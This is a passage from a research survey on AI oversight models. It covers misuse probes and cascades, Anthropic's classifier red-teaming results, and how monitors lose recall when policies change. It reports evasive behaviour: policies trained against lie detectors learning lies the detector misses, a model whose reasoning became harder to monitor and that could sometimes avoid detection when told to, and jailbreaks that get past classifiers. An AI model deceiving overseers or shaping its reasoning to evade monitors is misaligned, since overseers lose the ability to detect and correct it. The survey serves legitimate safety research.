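where $x_j$ is the policy's activations at token $j$, $w$ is the probe's learned weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which indicates an attack. If the user adds the same request to a codebase, so that the prompt has 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.99 and the probe lets it through.

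An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. With a single set of learned weights, known as a head, its score is

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\; v^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}.$$

Here $y_j$ is the activations after a small neural network has processed them, $v$ sets each token's score and $q$ sets its weight. This weighting delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens carry 99% of the total weight in a 200-token prompt, but less than 2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

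Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead takes the highest-scoring token for each of its $H$ heads and adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\; v_h^\top y_j.$$

Extra harmless text can raise this score but never lower it. If one harmless token in a million had a misleadingly high score, a 500-token prompt would contain at least one such token about 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

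Their rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score. Text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage, and one stray token usually affects the score less than it would with MultiMax.

The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. The upper rows show false alarms on harmless prompts, and the lower rows show the share of attacks missed.

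| Test | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| False alarms: long prompts with code | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
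| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several messages | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Better pooling nearly solved the problem of length. It also helped with attacks over several messages, but the rolling-window probe still missed a quarter of them, perhaps because the training data contained only 41 examples. Better pooling made little difference to attacks that another language model had rewritten as narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many of these narrative attacks, but it flagged more of the harmless security questions.

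Training on long prompts would also have solved the length problem. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much. So the new pooling methods mainly reduced the cost of handling a shift that the researchers already knew about.

### Cascades

A language model handles some unfamiliar prompts better than a probe, but running one on every prompt is expensive. A cascade saves money by using the language model only when the probe is uncertain. If $p$ is the probe's score and $t_0$ and $t_1$ are two thresholds, the rule is

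$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } p \le t_0, \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } t_0 < p < t_1, \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } p \ge t_1. \end{cases}$$

In Kramár and colleagues' best cascade, the rolling-window probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, at roughly 1/50 of the cost of using Flash on every prompt. These figures are hard to reconcile, because using Flash on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about 1/12 as much as using it on all of them. The prompts passed on may have been unusually short, or the share may have been smaller, since an appendix puts it at about 3%. The error bars are wide, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for better accuracy.

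A cascade can be more accurate than its language model alone because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. Kramár and colleagues found that passing more prompts from the probe to the language model eventually increased the error rate.

However, the language model can't catch an attack that it never receives. If the probe confidently allows 30% of some new kind of attack, the cascade will miss at least 30%, however good its second stage is. The probe therefore has to avoid giving unfamiliar attacks very low scores, even if it doesn't classify them correctly. A probe that averages over a long prompt would give some of them very low scores.

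### Anthropic's classifiers and their red-teaming results

Anthropic's system is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues developed it in stages, and Anthropic paid outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to test each version. They tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

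| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

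The exchange classifier, which judges each answer in the context of its conversation, halved the rate of vulnerabilities but used 50% more compute. In the two-stage cascade, a smaller language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, partly because of newer models and better engineering.

In the final system, a probe replaces the smaller language model and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For these exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier:

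$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of past attacks, the larger classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's scores than with the smaller classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues also faced harm that occupies only part of a text. Their training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the policy is still writing it, and a harmful exchange often begins innocently. During training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at position $t$ in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the average score and $\tau$ is a constant. Positions with low average scores therefore count for little, so training doesn't push the probe to flag the innocent opening. The averaging also stops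 a single misleading token from causing a false alarm, much as the rolling window does in the Gemini probes.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The result is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the rate for the oldest system in the table, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed some of the questions and rewards since the tests of that system. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

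The savings are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, and that it refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, down 87% from 0.38% in the 2025 system. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the oldest system in the table, and the two-stage cascade without a probe refused fewer requests than the new system.

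### Why the companies use a separate layer

Both companies also train their policies to refuse harmful requests, but neither relies on this alone. Kramár and colleagues think current training methods are not robust enough. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that when Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned a policy on successful attacks in preliminary experiments, its resistance did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from text to code. The paper also notes that a separate classifier requires no change to the policy's training. To cover a new threat, the company can rewrite the classifier's constitution and generate new training data from it.

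The same researchers compared the defences on a sample of prompts from red-teamers. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% of the time against one trained to refuse. An input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even for the undefended model, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. In a separate test about chemical weapons, which included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

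These results show that classifiers add a lot of protection to a policy with ordinary refusal training. Because the classifiers had specialised training on the dangerous subject, the results don't establish that work on classifiers is more effective than the same amount of work on the policy. A fairer test would train the policy on the same synthetic data. The preliminary fine-tuning experiments come closest to this, but the paper gives no figures for them. BELLS found that language models often answer requests they classify as harmful, which suggests that refusal training leaves some of a model's ability to recognise harm unused.

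Neither approach has solved the problem of adaptive attackers, who keep changing their methods in response to a defence.

### How a false-positive limit restricts the gains

Lowering the threshold of almost any classifier makes it catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* was designed mainly for robustness and refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would be unacceptable in a product.

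The limit has to be strict because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate. Out of 10 million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. If the company accepted a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier would block about 100,000 harmless requests and could catch at most 10 more harmful ones.

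A simple model shows how such a limit affects the value of better generalisation. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful requests both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their means are a distance $d$ apart. If the false-positive rate may be at most $F$, then

$$\text{recall} = \Phi(d - z_F), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big).$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$, and $z_F$ is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability $F$. The table applies these formulas to Fomin's AUC figures for familiar and unfamiliar data, and to a hypothetical classifier halfway between them.

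| Classifier | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.996 | 98% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar data, half the loss recovered | 0.954 | 77% | 24% |
| Unfamiliar data | 0.912 | 61% | 12% |

With the looser limit, recovering half of the lost AUC raises recall by 16 points, more than 40% of the recall lost to the shift. With the stricter limit, it raises recall by only 12 points, less than a fifth of the loss. Real scores don't follow this model exactly, but a developer who reports only AUC could greatly overstate the practical benefit of better generalisation.

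The Gemini results also show that a stricter limit on false alarms can make classifiers miss many more attacks. Early in the work, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts 50 times as heavily as missed attacks. They later reduced this to 10 times, the weighting used for the results above, because the classifiers were missing too many attacks. Under the earlier weighting, the rolling-window probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of the attacks rewritten as narratives instead of 42%. The 28-point increase on narratives is far larger than the 5 points that the rolling window had gained over simple averaging.

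Changing a language model's instructions doesn't avoid the trade-off either. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original prompt, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. In Fomin's tests, four versions of a prompt detected between 11% and 93% of prompt injections, but the version that detected the most also flagged 19% of harmless inputs.

Better generalisation to harmless inputs can be as valuable as better generalisation to attacks. If a classifier gives high scores to an unfamiliar but harmless kind of code, the company has to raise the threshold for everyone, and the classifier then misses attacks it would otherwise have caught. This is one reason Anthropic's constitution lists permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, as well as forbidden ones.

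A cascade allows more false positives at its first stage, so Anthropic's probe can send 5.5% of traffic to the second stage although the whole system refuses only 0.05%. In the simple model, a first stage with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 61% of unfamiliar attacks, compared with 12% at a rate of 0.1%. The second stage must then distinguish these attacks from harmless exchanges that resemble them, and at Anthropic's rates it can refuse only about one in every 110 exchanges it receives.

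## How behavioural monitors fail when the policy they watch changes

A behavioural monitor can fail for three reasons when its developer changes the policy it watches. The new version may have different activations or a different writing style from the version used to build the monitor. Training on ordinary tasks may change the reasoning that the monitor reads. If the developer uses the monitor's verdicts to train the policy, the training removes the bad outputs that the monitor catches and leaves the ones it misses. New labels can often adapt a monitor to a new version, but they can't restore evidence that has disappeared from the policy's reasoning.

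### A new version of the policy

An activation probe's weights fit one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for every new model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many labelled examples this takes. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels, for six tasks such as recognising false statements and harmful requests. They define a probe's error as 1 minus its AUC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family, the error of one type of probe is roughly

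$$E(N,D) = E_N + (0.5 - E_N)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E_N = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}.$$

Here $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $D$ is the number of labels, and $E_N$ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels.

With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.32 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.18 for one with 72 billion. With 10,000 labels, the errors are 0.14 and 0.08. A larger policy therefore needs fewer labels for an equally good probe. The constants differ between families and tasks, but Wu and Wei's formulas, when fitted to the smaller models in a family, predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The number of labels needed to replace a probe is therefore fairly predictable.

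These predictions apply to test examples that resemble the training examples. All of the examples were texts given to the model, not instances of its own misbehaviour, so a probe that is good at recognising false statements in a text might still be poor at recognising when the policy itself is lying.

Developers often have to rely on examples of misbehaviour written by people, because the policy misbehaves too rarely to supply its own. If the harmless examples are the policy's own outputs and a person wrote the harmful ones, a probe can separate them by recognising which text the policy would not have written. It would then miss real misbehaviour, which the policy does write. Developers can measure this failure using a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour. *Testing few shot coup probes* trained probes on answers with a hostile phrase added by hand, and tested them on answers where the model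 had followed an instruction to end with that phrase. It then replaced some of the hand-made training examples with the model's own.

A change in the policy's style can also affect a monitor's accuracy, even when the policy's behaviour stays the same. *A deception probe result changed* describes a test of probes for deliberately poor answers on a model with 3 billion parameters. Putting these answers into a fixed template raised the AUC by 0.21 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole answer, and lowered it by 0.19 for one that used only the last four tokens. These figures predate a correction to how the training answers were constructed, so they are only a hint of how large the effect can be. A monitor that reads text does not use the policy's activations, but a new style can still mislead it.

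### Training that changes the reasoning

Many current policies write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text is useful to a monitor because reinforcement learning usually rewards the outcome and affects the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning may therefore reveal things that training has taught the policy not to show in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. But rewarding only outcomes also gives the policy no incentive to keep its reasoning informative.

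OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully on average. However, on tasks that the policy could do with less reasoning, the reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI was still reassuring in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

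OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the tests, a second model acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. OpenAI scored the answers by combining recall with the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly passed. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

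| What the monitor could read | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Generally lower |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence, and some of Astra's reasoning was almost empty. When Astra reasoned at length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two of the test settings. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when told to.

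This comparison can't isolate the effect of training on tasks, because Astra and Sol differ in many other ways. A separate test, which gives better evidence, measured whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This is a warning sign because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also do so for other reasons. Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

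Better generalisation would do little for a monitor that lacks evidence. A monitor that reads only the policy's reasoning can't recover an intention that the policy never wrote down, however well its developer trained it. The developer could give the monitor other evidence, such as actions or activations, or work on the policy so that its reasoning stays informative. In earlier work, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. When evidence is missing, then, some of the best ways to improve monitoring are changes to the policy.

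A decline in monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the same 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. If the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, these figures exaggerate the improvement. But assuming few false alarms, its recall for Astra would have to be less than half its recall for Sol to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely, since many of the worst actions are recognisable without reading the model's reasoning. Astra probably did behave better in the simulation, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the monitor recorded.

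OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection, though it also describes preserving chain-of-thought monitorability as a core goal of the company's research. In the system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that alignment generalises. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. One difficult model is limited evidence for such a precise forecast, but OpenAI itself expects that if future models showed similar declines, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

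### Training on the monitor's verdicts

A monitor can also lose recall even if the policy's style and reasoning stay the same. In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, the monitor caught 99% of the 900 easy harmful cases and 20% of the 100 hard ones, or 911 in all.

Now suppose that the developer discards everything the monitor flags and trains the policy to reproduce the rest. Assume that there are no false alarms and that the policy learns to match the remaining outputs exactly. Of the 99,089 outputs that remain, 9 are easy harmful cases and 80 are hard ones, so harmful outputs fall from 1% of the total to about 0.09%. But most of those that are left are hard to spot, and the monitor's recall on the new policy is

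$$\frac{9 \times 0.99 + 80 \times 0.20}{89} \approx 28\%.$$

The table gives the figures for every 100,000 outputs, including a second round of the same procedure.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 1,000 | 90 | 65 |
| Flagged | 911 | 25 | 13 |
| Undetected | 89 | 65 | 52 |
| Recall | 91.1% | 28.0% | 20.1% |

The policy is safer after each round, and less harm gets past the monitor. But the monitor's verdicts have become a poor guide to how safe the policy is. A developer who saw 25 flags and still assumed a recall of 91% would estimate about 28 harmful outputs, when there were 90. Discarding the flagged cases is enough to cause this, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

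The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the policy only imitates the remaining outputs, which barely increases the share of hard cases. Reinforcement learning could make hard cases much more common if they earned high rewards, just as it makes a reward model's errors more common in over-optimisation. If the surviving hard cases became 40% more frequent after the first round, slightly more harm would go undetected than before any training.

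### When lie detectors make policies honest

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when a monitor influences the training rewards. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. They trained a lie detector, a probe on the model's activations, on 5% of the examples. Simulated raters then compared the remaining pairs with the detector's help.

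The raters preferred a lie to a truthful answer unless the detector caught the lie. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters therefore chose an undetected lie over a truthful answer 73% of the time, but chose a detected lie only about 12% of the time.

(Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but their stated rewards imply 12%.) They used the raters' choices to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had some training in honesty.

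The result depended first on the detector's recall. With a recall of 95%, a policy trained by reinforcement learning lied in only 8% of its answers. When recall was below about 70%, reinforcement learning usually produced policies that lied most of the time without detection. This was not because lying paid in general. If the detector's recall is $t$, the average reward for a lie is

$$-1 \times t + 2 \times (1-t) = 2 - 3t,$$

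which is lower than the reward for the truth whenever recall is above one third. At a recall of 57%, an average lie earned only 0.29 points, yet 93% of the trained policy's answers were lies. Training had selected the kinds of lie that the detector missed, as in the filtering example, and made them common.

A strong KL penalty also favoured honesty, because it kept the policy close to a reference policy that was mostly honest. At a recall of about 70%, the rate of lying fell towards zero as the penalty increased, but at about 90% the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

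The training method made a large difference too. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of recall. A policy trained by reinforcement learning writes new answers and gets a score for each, so it receives much more direct feedback about which lies succeed. However, DPO usually produces a less capable policy.

A developer can raise the detector's recall by accepting more false alarms. In these experiments, recall was about 68% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at a rate of 1%. A 1% rate could be too high for a misuse classifier that blocks users' requests, but it can be acceptable in training, where a false alarm only sends a truthful answer to a more careful rater.

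When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model that predicted the assigned rewards better, policies generally became more deceptive at the same level of recall. The assigned rewards favoured undetected lies, and the better reward model reproduced that fault more accurately. Improving one overseeing model can therefore make the policy worse if another supplies flawed labels.

It is unclear whether the favourable conditions would hold for the largest models. Lie detectors tend to improve as models grow, but a larger reward model may also be able to learn from fewer missed lies. Developers also now often use weak KL penalties when they train reasoning models. The experiments drew the detector's training and test examples from the same dataset. Cundy and Gleave note that real developers might have to train a detector on written lies and use it on lies the policy generates, and they want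 more research before anyone relies on that.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that separate grading from monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, but they should not have access to the policy's step-by-step reasoning. This means the policy gets no direct reward for reasoning that looks innocent. A separate live monitor with high recall checks for misbehaviour and can pause the run.

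OpenAI had already broken this rule by accident, when graders in some of its training runs read the model's reasoning. Its investigation found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. Limited grading may therefore do little harm, but that is weak evidence that deliberate, prolonged grading is safe. Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, since Astra's monitorability fell without significant direct grading.

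The filtering example can also show what a developer gives up by keeping a monitor out of training. Suppose the company has a second monitor that catches 60% of easy cases and 60% of hard cases, and that its misses are independent of the first monitor's within each kind. The company runs both monitors on the final policy, regardless of which ones it used for filtering.

| Monitors used in training | Harmful outputs per 100,000 | Missed by both monitors |
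|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 36 |
| First only | 90 | 26 |
| Both | 36 | 10 |

On these assumptions, using both monitors in training prevents the most harm. The second monitor's recall is 60% in every row because it catches easy and hard cases equally often. After training with the first monitor alone, the second would flag about 54 outputs, from which the developer could correctly estimate that 90 were harmful. But a real monitor would find some kinds of case harder than others, so training on its verdicts would probably lower its recall, as it did for the first monitor, which is the reason to keep the second monitor out of training. The assumption of pure imitation also matters more as the developer adds monitors, because under reinforcement learning the policy may learn to produce the cases that all of them miss.

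It is therefore better to use one monitor in training, under the conditions that favoured honesty, and keep another out of it. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend a recall above 90%, a training method with little exploration, a strong KL penalty and a separate held-out monitor. If a developer has only one good monitor, the case for keeping it out of training is stronger, especially when undetected misbehaviour could be catastrophic. The held-out monitor must also make different mistakes from the one used in training, or its recall will fall too. If the developer keeps discarding training runs that the held-out monitor flags, this will gradually select for policies that it misses, although choosing between ten finished runs is far weaker selection than scoring every output.

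Random checks can reveal some of what a monitor misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that OpenAI set out in October 2026. Activation probes screen an agent's activity, and an AI reviewer examines whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of what they pass. After one round in the filtering example, such a sample would contain about 3 of the 65 undetected cases per 100,000 outputs. With enough traffic, the developer could estimate the probes' recall from these cases, but only if the reviewer recognises the harm.

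These checks matter most during training, when the policy changes fastest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring at this stage because it is less certain of the policy's alignment. It evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will soon study whether training rewarded subversion and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

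## Whether better overseeing models also speed up capabilities

Work on an overseeing model has less differential benefit if it also makes policies more capable, or if the improvement would have happened anyway. If a safety team builds a monitor that commercial research or larger language models would have produced a year later, the team's work reduces risk only during that year.

Added capability is mainly a concern for reward models, because they supply the policy's training signal.

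### Reward models that open new tasks to training

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a simple program can check the policy's answers, but many questions have answers that such a program can't check. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the maths problems in their exam data had a single number or term as the answer, and the share was 45.4% across a wider range of subjects.

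They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge whether a policy's final answer matched an expert's. Its training data were 160,000 judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times as large. They then trained policies on college exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. They rewarded some policies using the reward model's scores and others using a rule that looked for the expert's answer in the policy's text.

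The policy answered 15.0% of the exam questions correctly before training. After training on 20,000 examples, it answered 26.2% correctly with the rule and 30.8% with the reward model. At 100,000 examples, its accuracy had fallen to 16.9% with the rule but risen to 35.0% with the reward model.

The reward model also worked on two collections of questions that were not in its training data. Su and colleagues trained new policies on 30,000 questions from each collection. Policies trained with the reward model reached 39.8% accuracy on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% on WebInstruct, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with the rule. The reward model generalised well enough to provide a useful training signal on questions it had never seen, which made these policies more capable.

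Judging an answer is easier with an expert's answer to compare it with, so these results don't show that a reward model can extend training to questions nobody has answered. The grading may also have favoured the reward model, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was used both to train it and to grade the trained policies. In a separate check, however, Qwen's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

Better generalisation can also help a critic, or value model, which estimates how likely the policy is to succeed from a partly finished solution. Training uses these estimates to work out which steps deserve credit. An ordinary critic outputs a number immediately. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a generative critic, which reasons in writing before giving its estimate. The table compares the two critics' mean squared errors on questions increasingly unlike their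 training data.

| Questions | Distribution shift | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | high | 0.058 | 0.030 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage was at least about twice as large under distribution shift as on familiar questions. The generative critic also produced a slightly better policy, which averaged 51.9% accuracy on six maths tests, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary critic. Most of that gain came from two tests, and each training step took about 2.1 times as much compute as with the ordinary critic.

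Shan and colleagues distinguish critics from reward models, because a critic doesn't change what training rewards on average. A better critic helps the policy learn faster how to get high scores, even if the reward model gives those scores to wrong answers. Improving a critic's generalisation is therefore mostly capability work.

A safety team may use a better way of training reward models only for labels such as honesty, but once it publishes the method, other developers can apply it to their own labels. Safety work on the policy can also improve capabilities. In OpenAI's experiments on beneficial traits, the training that made the policy safer also made it better at software tasks.

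### Overseers that give no training signal

Misuse classifiers and behavioural monitors don't make the policy more capable unless developers use their outputs in training. A probe that finds a harmful request inside a million-token prompt leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It affects AI progress only indirectly, by helping companies sell products more easily or release them sooner.

If a developer trains on a monitor's verdicts, the monitor becomes part of the reward. A monitor that catches cheating on programming tasks could then make the policy a better programmer, because cheating would no longer earn a high score. Keeping one monitor out of training helps preserve its recall and also avoids this capability gain.

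### A test for progress that comes anyway

Overseeing models may improve without special effort on safety. Greenblatt expected commercial pressure to keep making RLHF more efficient, and developers can also build overseers from better language models as they become available.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a test of whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability. Their title is a term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They first put the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks into a matrix $B$, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component $v_1$, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If $s$ is the list of the models' safety scores, the test computes

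$$c = Bv_1, \qquad \rho = \text{corr}(c, s).$$

$c$ contains each model's capability score, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. The correlation is 1 if the more capable model always has the higher safety score, and −1 if it always has the lower one. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in capability benchmark scores among 26 chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
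|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

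Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models were better at recognising ethical behaviour, but no better at behaving ethically in these tests. If this pattern is general, judgement will improve more than behaviour by default, which is a reason to spend safety effort on the policy. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between judgement and behaviour without measuring it for each benchmark.

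A correlation across models in this test doesn't establish that capability caused the higher safety scores, since the developers of the most capable models may do more safety training. A high correlation doesn't mean that safety will improve fast enough, either. The test also can't show whether safety work adds capability, because it only measures how the two vary together.

Other researchers have used the test to choose benchmarks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), for example, used its data to select nine safety benchmarks whose scores general capability doesn't explain.

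### Applying the test to reward models and monitors

The closest equivalent for reward models is *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025). It used the same preference data to turn 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models. It then compared each reward model's score on RewardBench with the original model's scores on 33 common benchmarks. Scores on several of these benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench score.

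A company that kept its old preference data but started from a better language model could therefore expect a higher RewardBench score. But general benchmarks were less useful for identifying the very best starting models. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%.

Specialised training can matter more than size. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), the accuracy of general Llama 3.1 models on *RewardBench* safety comparisons rose from 64.0% with 8 billion parameters to 73.0% with 70 billion and 77.6% with 405 billion. Skywork-8B, trained as a reward model, scored 92.7%, though some of its lead may come from training data that resemble the benchmark. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) also found that stronger models were not always better at judging the safety of agents' actions, and attributed this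 to a lack of targeted training.

These results concern fixed sets of answers, and size may help a reward model less against a policy that searches for its errors. Shan and colleagues found that, even on fixed data, ordinary critics with 14 billion parameters were about as inaccurate as those with 0.6 billion, and only the generative critics improved reliably with size.

In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI tested whether larger classifiers resist attacks better, using older language models trained as classifiers. The attacks added 10 tokens to a text, such as a spam email, to change the classifier's verdict. Among classifiers that had not been hardened against attacks, larger ones were only slightly more robust on average. Chance differences in training could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

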